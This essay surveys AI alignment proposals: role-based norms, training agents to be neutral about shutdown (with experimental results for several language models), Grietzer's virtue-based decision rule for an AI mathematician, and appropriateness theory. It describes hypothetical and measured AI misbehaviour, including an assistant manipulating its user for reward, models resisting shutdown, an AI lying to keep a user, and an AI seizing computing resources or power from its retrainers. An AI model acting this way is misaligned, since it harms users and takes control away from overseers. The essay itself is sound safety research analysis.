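People's preferences also change. If the woman changes her mind because she has learned something, her assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But preferences can also change when people take up a new way of life, or practise an art until they come to appreciate it, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed than the other. An assistant that only has to satisfy her preferences might do best by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

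Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would take the standard from the system's role instead. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant:

- doesn't assume that it knows what its user wants, or that what she wants in one setting is what she wants in another;
- helps her to think about hard choices without pretending to know which option is best;
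- understands the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating them;
- respects other people, which may mean talking her out of a harmful act or refusing to help with it.

They intend this list as a starting point, and think society should decide collectively what the norms are.

Developers already do some of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they chose. Developers often call this alignment with human preferences, but they usually ask raters which answer is more truthful or follows instructions better. Those are judgements of how well the model does its job, and may differ from what the raters would like for themselves. Constitutional AI makes the standard more explicit by setting it out in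 written principles, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers.

How we describe the aim of training affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose most raters don't notice that a joke is antisemitic, and the model learns to tell such jokes. If the aim was to satisfy the raters' preferences, nothing has gone wrong. If the aim was to avoid harm, the developers chose the wrong raters and should have given more weight to the people the jokes would hurt.

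### When norms conflict or people disagree

The woman might ask her assistant to write letter A for the pharmacy job. Its role includes helping her, but also respecting the patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use formal logics of argument to calculate which conclusions are still defensible after the arguments against them are considered. They admit that several incompatible sets of conclusions may be defensible. Wang's objection that role norms can leave options unranked therefore still applies.

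They could accept this, since a good assistant hands hard choices back to its user. That works for a choice of holiday, which mainly affects the user, but not for the reference letter, because letting the woman choose already favours her over the patients. The people affected would need to have agreed beforehand on a rule for references.

This contractualist proposal is based on agreement. According to it, norms are easier for a system to learn than everybody's preferences, and companies with different interests could accept those norms. Optimising humanity's combined preferences would require a calculation too complex to carry out, and whoever controlled the system that did it would have enormous power.

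People may not agree, however, on which norms an AI system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the system can follow norms that people would agree on if they negotiated. If a system hardly affects anyone outside the group that uses it, each group can run its own version. They also expect people to agree more easily on some rules than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. In the most dangerous cases, one group's system harms another group, and for these they hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

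Even if people agree, the agreement may be unjust because some had no better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think mutual benefit isn't enough, and want standards that nobody could reasonably reject. But a stricter test of fairness makes agreement harder to reach, and when the agreement is hypothetical, somebody has to judge what people would have accepted. If the developer makes that judgement, the patients are not much better protected than before.

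### Steering people towards easy requests

A general-purpose assistant works in many contexts, so a designer might give it a different reward function for each. If the assistant tries to maximise its total reward, it has a reason to influence which contexts it is in.

Suppose an AI assistant earns 9 points for each email it edits and 5 for each tax question, because tax questions often go wrong. On an ordinary day its user has two emails and six tax questions, worth 2 × 9 + 6 × 5 = 48 points. The assistant could get her to bring five emails and three tax questions instead, worth 5 × 9 + 3 × 5 = 60, by telling her that her taxes can wait and that her emails sound abrupt. If it loses 2 points for the time spent persuading her, it still gains 10.

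Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would remove this incentive by making the assistant's preferences complete only within a context. They group possible histories by schedule, meaning which contexts occur and when. The assistant ranks all the histories that share a schedule, but has no preference between histories with different schedules. On a day when the user brings six tax questions, it prefers earning 48 points to 40. It has no preference between earning 48 on that day and 58 on the day with more emails, so the extra 10 points give it no reason to steer her.

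The two days have to be incomparable for the assistant, as the two options were for Sartre's student. If the assistant were indifferent between them, one more point in favour of the day with more emails would be enough to make it start steering towards that day.

But an assistant with no preference between schedules might still steer its user by chance. To prevent this, it would also need a disposition to leave the schedule alone. A disposition never to give anything up for a different schedule would protect her only when steering requires a sacrifice, and a chatbot may be able to steer her with a few well-chosen words without giving anything up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale. They also point out that a system which does a limited amount of work on each request and then stops doesn't need them.

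### No preference about when to shut down

An agent that maximises its total reward may try to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is like moving to a context that gives no further reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues based their solution on one by Elliott Thornley, who also proposed the rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer doing more work to less before a shutdown at noon, but it would have no preference between any run that ends at noon and any that ends at six.

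In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. They argue that training an agent to choose at random between earlier and later shutdown is less alarming than it may seem, because a deployed agent can rarely choose exactly when it will stop. It can only make some times more likely than others, and they expect it not to give anything up to do so. An agent that did would be like someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

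The argument assumes that an agent with no preference between two outcomes would rather not give anything up to make one of them more likely, and that resisting shutdown always means giving something up. Thornley and colleagues find it plausible but "somewhat speculative". If the argument succeeds, the agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to change how likely each shutdown time is. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) compare a neutral agent to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any given moment.

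One of their tests shows how this differs from maximising expected utility. A language model has to summarise a legal case. It can also spend time on a script that would probably keep it running longer, but doing so would make the summary worse.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown time alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
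| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will write the script. A neutral agent compares the scores for each shutdown time separately. Since 3 is better than 1 and 9 is better than 7, it leaves the shutdown time alone.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method puts an agent through the same task many times without letting it remember its earlier attempts. In the gridworld experiments it earns coins, and the reward for a coin of value *c* is

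λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the current attempt, *N* is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which the researchers set at 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one on its first two attempts. On the third, another short run multiplies its reward by 0.9, and a long run multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

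Thornley and colleagues first tested this on simple agents in a small grid, with a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing each length half the time. An agent that chose one length 80 per cent of the time would score 0.72. They defined usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given its chosen length. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, while agents trained by the new method scored 0.99 and 0.90. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

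In 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. Agents trained by the new method scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. They also scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 or 0.64 for ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The ordinary agents had been more useful on the training grids, so choosing at random may have kept the agents trained by the new method from fitting those grids too closely.

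In April 2026 the researchers also reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model. They later found that their language-model results were partly due to the order in which they had listed the options. They repeated the experiments with larger models and randomly ordered options. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, as updated in October 2026, reports that four language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality after the new training, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary fine-tuning. All four scored at least 0.99 for usefulness.

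In training, the models chose their own shutdown times. In the test with the script, they can only change the probabilities. The table shows how often each model paid to do so.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |

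The method reduced paying by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but every model still paid in at least about two thirds of its answers. A fully neutral agent would never pay. When paying raised the expected score only slightly, the models paid less often, between 45 and 73 per cent of the time.

The models seem to have learned something about shutdown times from the new training, rather than just becoming more random in general. The researchers tested for randomness with questions on which changing the shutdown time improved the score whenever shutdown came, and the models still chose to change it at least 95 per cent of the time on average. In the test with small gains, Qwen paid in 44.6 per cent of its answers, down from 62.1 per cent before fine-tuning, and randomness alone wouldn't push that rate below half. But the models only answered written questions about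 shutdown, so the results don't show how they would behave while doing real work on a computer.

### The price of neutrality

A neutral agent gives up a longer run even when the extra time would be very valuable. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes neutral agents perform much worse at some tasks. If the late summary in the test scored 100, or 98 with the script, writing the script would raise the expected score from 36.95 to 73.75, but a neutral agent would still not write it. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you should never pay taxes because you will be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. That argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely.

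Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one because it takes the length of the run as given. They want the agent to forgo the 73.75, since an agent that would give something up for more time might also do so to stop people from switching it off. People who want the better summary can give the agent more time themselves. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training.

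Thorstad thinks researchers haven't yet shown that it would be hard to shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares about what people want could likewise take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. In one experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that requesting another maths problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. But when other researchers told three leading models how to shut themselves down, all three complied.

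This evidence is encouraging about models that understand and respect such requests, but Thornley and colleagues want neutrality mainly as a backup safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals. They admit that neutrality might be as hard to train as good goals, but they expect it to be easier because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long a run lasted.

### Whether neutrality would last

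Further training might remove an agent's neutrality. Ordinary fine-tuning on tasks with a choice of shutdown time lowered Qwen's neutrality from 0.23 to 0.03. But that model had never had the new training, and the reported experiments don't test how ordinary training affects a model that is already neutral. The researchers suggest that companies apply the new reward to their existing training tasks. That might prevent the problem, but only if companies do this whenever they retrain the model.

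Competition could have a similar effect. If agents that spend resources to run for longer do more work, customers may choose them, and companies would have a reason to stop training for neutrality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite economics research on how competitive markets protect people from exploitation when their preferences violate expected-utility theory. But that protection wouldn't stop a company from losing customers to a rival whose agents run for longer.

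An agent might also create other agents that aren't neutral. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one commenter concedes that the proposal doesn't rule this out, because a neutral agent would create another agent if doing so helped with the task no matter when shutdown came. The commenter adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice what a neutral agent was doing, since it wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its actions and avoid an early shutdown. But an agent that could hide its actions without sacrificing anything might still do so.

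## An AI mathematician guided by a practice

During its run, a neutral agent still tries to score as highly as it can. In *After Orthogonality*, published in February 2026 in the online AI magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argued that this kind of maximising is the wrong model for AI because it is the wrong model for people. He claims that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. His main example is a research mathematician.

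### Practices instead of final goals

The essay's title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis treats an agent as a goal plus an ability to find means to it, much as expected-utility theory does.

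Grietzer doesn't show that the thesis is false, and he accepts that single-minded optimisers may be a natural kind of agent. By "natural" he means roughly that the kind is stable and easy to learn, and tends to arise in different cultures and perhaps in different sorts of mind. He argues that there is another natural kind, whose ends and means aren't separate.

The idea of a practice used here comes from Alasdair MacIntyre, the Scottish philosopher who wrote *After Virtue* (1981). For MacIntyre, a practice is a shared activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or medicine. He imagines a child who plays chess because an adult rewards him with sweets. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he cares about the analysis and imagination that chess demands, cheating no longer gets him what he wants.

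Grietzer uses "practice" more broadly, so that a friendship or one person's mathematical work can also count as one. For him, a practice consists of actions, habits, standards and resources that together sustain and develop themselves. An action is part of a practice in much the same way as, for Thompson, breaking eggs is part of making an omelette.

A mathematician has goals in the everyday sense, such as proving a lemma by Friday. Grietzer denies that the mathematician does all her work for the sake of some further state of the world. If a heart-to-heart talk were only a means to friendship, and research only a means to mathematics, it would be hard to say where the good of friendship or mathematics lay. She still wants mathematics to advance, so her work isn't a ritual.

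### Terence Tao on good mathematics

Grietzer bases his example on the mathematician Terence Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?*, which lists 21 qualities that a piece of mathematics can have. It may be rigorous, elegant, deep or useful, or explain a subject well to outsiders. Tao says these qualities have no obvious ranking, and that which ones matter most depends on the state of the field. A field that pursued only one or two would eventually decline. Its members might, for example, keep finding shorter proofs of classical results but never discover anything new.

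Tao has noticed that mathematics that is good in one way tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways. He tentatively suggests that a single notion of quality may lie behind the list. Without this connection between the qualities, the list could have left him with a scoring problem like that of the woman who had to choose between three reference letters.

His evidence is the history of Szemerédi's theorem. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of any length. Klaus Roth proved this for sequences of three numbers, and Endre Szemerédi proved it for every length. Szemerédi's proof included a way of approximating huge networks by simpler ones, which other mathematicians used for many unrelated problems. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers later found quite different proofs, and each led to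 new research.

Ben Green and Tao drew on several of these methods to prove that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of any length. (The primes 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 are one of length five.) They also used a construction from a paper that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had retracted because of an unrelated error. So even a paper with a mistake can be good mathematics in Tao's sense if it leads to further mathematics.

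A utility theorist could split Tao's account into an assignment of values to proofs, theorems and explanations, and an empirical theory about which work leads to more of them. Grietzer thinks this misreads Tao, who treats the fact that good work leads to more good work as evidence of what good work is.

Grietzer thinks people reason in the same way about other values. They defend research in quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that technology is its whole point. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, Grietzer takes that as support for valuing freedom for itself. A utility theorist may instead suspect that freedom is only a means to health and comfort, and that counting it separately counts the same good twice.

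That does seem to be how people argue, but we can't use the connection to tell which things are good. Corruption leads to more corruption, and Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. He claims only that good mathematics must have this tendency, and compares it to health. A healthy tiger tends to be healthy five minutes later, as does a healthy human, but this doesn't tell us what makes either of them healthy.

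The account also looks circular, because good mathematics is partly whatever leads to more good mathematics. Grietzer points to PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, as a possible model. In PageRank, a page is important if important pages link to it, but a computer can start with equal scores and adjust them until they stop changing. He doubts that this fully explains values, but PageRank shows that a circular definition can have a definite answer.

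### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer sums up the mathematician's attitude in the formula "promote x x-ingly". She wants mathematics to flourish, and she tries to bring this about by doing excellent mathematics. This makes sense only if the best mathematical work is also roughly the work that does most for the future of the subject. Grietzer allows for exceptions, such as a billionaire promising to give $100 billion to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. In that case, the long division would help mathematics more than any theorem could.

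The formula also excludes things that aren't mathematics, such as bribing a journal editor. Grietzer reads *On Fraud*, a paper by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, as showing that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably resort to fraud. If scientists submit honest work, others can test it and build on whatever survives, so the future of the subject doesn't depend on any one person's theory of where it should go.

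A utility theorist can accept this as a reason to adopt a policy against fraud, just as she accepted the traveller's habit of ignoring small savings. Grietzer replies that there is no well-defined total for such a policy to maximise. For example, a maximiser who considers Aristotle's work the greatest achievement in philosophy would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. Someone trying to write a good philosophy paper never faces that question. But a foundation that can fund only one of two philosophy departments does have to compare separate futures for the subject, and the formula gives it little help.

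### Two scores for honesty

Honesty and kindness have no subject matter of their own, because a person can do anything honestly or kindly. Grietzer calls them adverbial practices, while philosophers usually call them virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* illustrates their role with the example of someone who needs help. A utilitarian will say that helping maximises well-being, someone who believes in moral rules will say that a rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist will say that it would be kind.

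For such qualities Grietzer proposes a decision rule. The agent gives each available act *a* the value

U(*a*) = f(honesty of *a*) + g(expected total honesty of the agent's later acts, given *a*)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower.

Suppose an AI assistant has to summarise research papers for a user who is thinking of switching to a rival system. The assistant could mark every doubtful claim in the summary. It could instead mark only the main ones and use the time saved to build a log of its sources, which would make its later answers more honest. Or it could keep the user for years by making her distrust the rival, either with a true but misleading remark or with a lie. Each option gets two scores. The first is the honesty of what the assistant does now, from 0 to 10. The second is 3*F*/(*F* + 500), where *F* is the total honesty of its later answers, so this score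 is always below 3.

| Option | Honesty now | Later honesty (*F*) | Second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every doubtful claim | 10 | 400 | 1.33 | 11.33 |
| Mark the main ones and build the log | 9.5 | 900 | 1.93 | 11.43 |
| Make a misleading remark | 2 | 10,000 | 2.86 | 4.86 |
| Lie about the rival | 0 | 10,000 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

An agent that followed Grietzer's rule would build the log, giving up half a point of honesty now for more later. It would never give up as much as 3 points now, however much honesty a lie might lead to later.

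An agent that maximised its total honesty would mislead the user or lie to her, since either would lead to thousands of fairly honest answers. Grietzer thinks such an agent could do something far worse and try to take power from people who might retrain it, in order to protect its honesty.

An agent with the fixed rule "never state a falsehood" wouldn't lie, but its rule permits the misleading remark. *Aligning to Virtues*, a similar proposal from early 2026, uses this difference to argue for virtues over rules, because an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly. The fixed rule also gives the agent no reason to build the log. Grietzer adds that many researchers expect advanced AI systems to find ways around prohibitions.

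The result depends on how slowly the second score grows as the total rises. If the assistant already expected a total of 10,000, doubling it would raise the second score only from 2.86 to 2.93, so the assistant would give up less than a tenth of a point of honesty now to become twice as honest later. Grietzer expects this kind of loss to be small in normal circumstances and thinks we should welcome it in abnormal ones, because an agent that sacrifices present honesty for a distant total may have the wrong idea of honesty.

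### Whether this is still maximising

Grietzer concedes that an agent of this kind can count as maximising expected utility, though its utility function looks unnatural. Any agent can be described that way, but a designer writes Grietzer's rule down beforehand and can use it to predict that the assistant won't lie. Grietzer rejects the idea that the value of an outcome hardly depends on whether the agent lied to get it. A utility theorist can reject that idea too, so the rule can be defended without the stronger claim that "rational people don't have goals".

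However, only the present act gets the first score. On the day before the choice, everything the assistant might do the next day falls under the second score. Lying would then score 2.86 and building the log 1.94, so the assistant would prefer lying the next day to building the log. When the day comes, it refuses to lie. Its preference reverses, as Ann's did over her second beer, though here its designers want the later preference.

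A sophisticated assistant might therefore arrange today for a false message to go out tomorrow, if doing so lowered its honesty rating by less than about 0.9 points. To prevent this, arranging a lie has to be rated as nearly as dishonest as telling one. Most people would rate it that way anyway, but the design's safety then depends on the rating as well as the rule.

### Training for a quality that sustains itself

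The rule is practical only if honest acts usually lead to more honest acts. An honest assistant may win people's trust, and so get more questions to answer honestly. If honesty usually drove users away to a system that lied, the assistant would lose most of its chances to answer honestly. Grietzer requires that there almost always be some very honest act that also strongly promotes later honesty. The most honest act need not be the one that promotes it best.

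Grietzer thinks qualities that meet this condition survive training better than goals do. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeded. Suppose a government sets up a secret police force to kill enemies of democracy, and raises its budget whenever it reports finding one. The force may grow until it becomes a threat to democracy. AI researchers worry that parts of an AI system could similarly develop their own aims. He argues that a government which promotes democracy democratically can hold its police to the same standard as itself. This helps only if somebody checks how the police behave, but a standard that applies to every part of a system gives the checker something to look for.

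In an appendix he describes a training scheme in which a language model rates each act for the quality and the total reward has a ceiling. He sets four conditions:

1. The quality must be natural enough that rewarding some examples of it leads the system to show it in new situations.
2. Acting well must usually build up the resources needed for acting well later. Someone could become a great stage actor by first becoming President of the United States, since directors would then want to work with him. He could also start in a regional theatre and gain skill and reputation by acting well, and these would be less useful for anything else.
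3. The system must be able to improve in the quality and in any ability its developers need at the same time, as an engineering manager can become more effective without becoming less nice.
4. Developers must be able to use the trained system to build a better rating, as judged by human experts, and then repeat the process.

Some jobs may not meet the third condition. An AI salesman could become both more honest and more persuasive for a while, but eventually a sale might require a lie. The fourth condition is risky because a small error in the first rating could grow with each repetition, unless the experts notice it.

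Any rating used as a reward also gives a system an incentive to score well without having the quality being rated. Tao warned about this problem in mathematics in a 2026 lecture, according to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026). He said the field is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance of them. He thinks AI tools are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. AI is already strong at producing proofs, he said, but people still have to do much of the work of explaining results and fitting them into the literature. A system rewarded for the number of proofs it produced would miss the part of good mathematics that matters most to Grietzer.

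The essay reports no experiment. In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, an earlier version of the proposal, Grietzer said he was agnostic about whether ordinary training would produce an agent with the two scores, even for a suitable quality. Training might instead produce an agent that maximises total honesty, or one that only looks honest to the rater. In Manifund's *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, he later applied for funding to spend three or four months working out his claims and beginning to test them.

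### Seizing computers to do mathematics

The safety of an AI mathematician that promotes mathematics only by doing mathematics depends on what counts as doing it, a question Grietzer raises. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician opens a programming tool, searches the web for papers and, in the worst case, "harvests Earth for compute", taking over the planet's resources to run more calculations.

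Anscombe's man at the pump shows why this is hard, because his filling the cistern and poisoning the household were the same action. If someone asked the AI why it was taking over a power station, it could answer that it was finishing a proof. If the takeover is part of proving the theorem, it may share the theorem's high score.

Grietzer calls his prospects here good but not simple. He thinks mathematics has natural boundaries, though there may be several good candidates for them, and that they are most stable when a separate "support practice" provides everything mathematics needs from outside. Couples therapy and building offices for mathematicians are both support practices, each with its own standards. A good therapist helps a couple without taking over their relationship, and someone who finds computers for a mathematician would similarly have rules about how to get them.

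This protects only the couple or the mathematician. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that harvests Earth for computing power to give one Martian couple better therapy. The standards of therapy don't clearly forbid this, so he turns to the general virtues, which apply to every activity. The AI should do mathematics, and get what it needs for mathematics, "carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly, sensitively".

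So the general virtues, rather than mathematics, prevent the seizure. This weakens the example, because Tao's account made it plausible that mathematical excellence sustains itself, and the case for kindness is less developed. Grietzer says that a general virtue has to rely more on the agent's decision rule, since it has no subject matter to guide it. He also leaves open how the virtues fit together. An AI could seize a power station without being dishonest if it announced its plan in advance. To prevent this, its respect for other people would have to outweigh its honesty and its mathematics. If two virtues conflict as evenly as the values of Sartre's student, the two-score rule doesn't determine which should prevail.

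Good mathematics can also do harm without any theft. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) criticises definitions like Tao's for assessing mathematics by its own standards, and proposes assessing separately whether it is ethically good. A fast way of factoring large numbers, for example, would be wonderful mathematics and would break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. An AI mathematician with Grietzer's virtues would presumably think about whom to tell before publishing it, but those virtues would again come from outside mathematics.

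### Objections to virtues for machines

A reader commenting on Grietzer's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, a newsletter post presenting the essay, asks what excellence would be for a machine. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the reader argues, the formula becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which is empty. If machines have some other excellence, Grietzer should explain what it is and why it would resemble human virtue. The reader adds that imposing human virtues on machines from outside is exactly what Grietzer tells people not to do to a practice.

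The first point is weaker than it looks, because an AI mathematician would be taking part in mathematics, which already has standards, and wouldn't need a practice of being a machine. The second is a stronger objection when applied to kindness and honesty, since they developed among people who depended on each other. Honesty might not sustain itself in an AI system that needs nobody's trust.

Readers of *Aligning to Virtues* raise a different doubt. One asks who would want the American aviation authority run by an AI that is committed to honesty and fairness but doesn't think hard about consequences, when what matters there is whether planes crash. Another replies that a powerful AI whose only aim was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Neither is quite fair to the other side. Grietzer's second score does let an agent consider consequences, but only for the honesty or kindness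 of its own later acts. He suggests that a richer version could add a third score for how other agents act. Even then, passengers' lives would matter only through what a kind or careful agent does about them.

The same commenter expects an AI that plays fair to lose to one that will do whatever it takes. Grietzer's condition implies that in ordinary circumstances the fair AI wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage, at least in promoting honesty or kindness. The essay's argument doesn't settle whether that also holds for money and power.

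### Asking what a person such as I would do

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have proposed another account of action without final goals. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people mostly act by asking themselves three questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

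Leibo and colleagues model the answering process on a language model, which continues a text in a likely way. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory supplies the facts that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The model contains no utilities. They treat working out which option has the highest expected value as one more procedure that people learn to follow where their society considers it appropriate.

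An AI guided by the practice of mathematics would not seize a power station, because mathematicians don't do that. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about a cleaning robot. Researchers once worried about how to specify that the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. A robot with a language model can already distinguish the two, and we can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

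Leibo and colleagues disagree with Grietzer about why standards last. They think the content of most norms is arbitrary and that approval and disapproval keep them in place, whereas he thinks honesty and kindness last partly because honesty leads to more honesty and kindness to more kindness. Their view better explains why good manners vary so much from place to place, but a mathematician who relied on it in a community that tolerated fraud would get the wrong answer to the third question. Grietzer's view gives an agent grounds to object to a bad custom.

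Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory explains everything utilities explain, and more simply. But it shares a weakness with utility theory, because any action can count as the completion of some pattern. To predict much, the theory needs an independent account of which patterns a person has learned.

### Anthropic's account of Claude's character

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published what it calls a constitution, a document on how it wants Claude to think and behave. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares the current version with the 2023 version. The 2023 version was a set of short rules for choosing between answers, which Anthropic took from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the current version, whose main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, Anthropic addresses Claude directly, gives reasons for every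 value and rule, and relies on broad ideas such as wisdom and virtue without defining them exactly.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that rules are predictable and make a model easier to evaluate, but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new ones. Documents of this kind still contain prohibitions and rules for settling conflicts, so Anthropic doesn't rely on virtue alone. Relying on judgement also has a drawback. As *Aligning to Virtues* acknowledges, the more freedom a system has in how it decides, the harder it is to tell whether its training has worked.

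One response is to turn the constitution back into something measurable. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to convert it into 329 criteria, each with a definition and a scoring scale, which developers can combine into an adjustable reward. The researchers score feedback that is too harsh separately from feedback that is too soft. They also use counterfactual tests for flattery, because a model that agrees with a user may think the user is right. Grietzer's rule needs ratings like these. But someone has to choose the weights, and a model could learn to satisfy all 329 criteria without having the judgement Anthropic wanted.

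An experiment with a much smaller model bears on Grietzer's first training condition. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions, one based on consequences, one on duties, one on Aristotle's virtues and one on obedience to humans. For each constitution, they trained copies of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers that followed the constitution. They trained some copies on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on requests about harassment or only on requests about illegal acts.

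Even the narrowly trained copies became safer on other kinds of request, and they tended to endorse the moral views of their own constitution. So a model can extend an ethical outlook beyond the examples it has seen. But this happened with all four constitutions, so it doesn't show that virtues have an advantage over goals or rules. Researchers also tested moral outlook only by asking models whether they would say things like "I aim to live my life striving to develop my virtues". To test the two-score rule, they would have to give a model the chance to tell a lie that would let it be more honest later, and see whether it refused.
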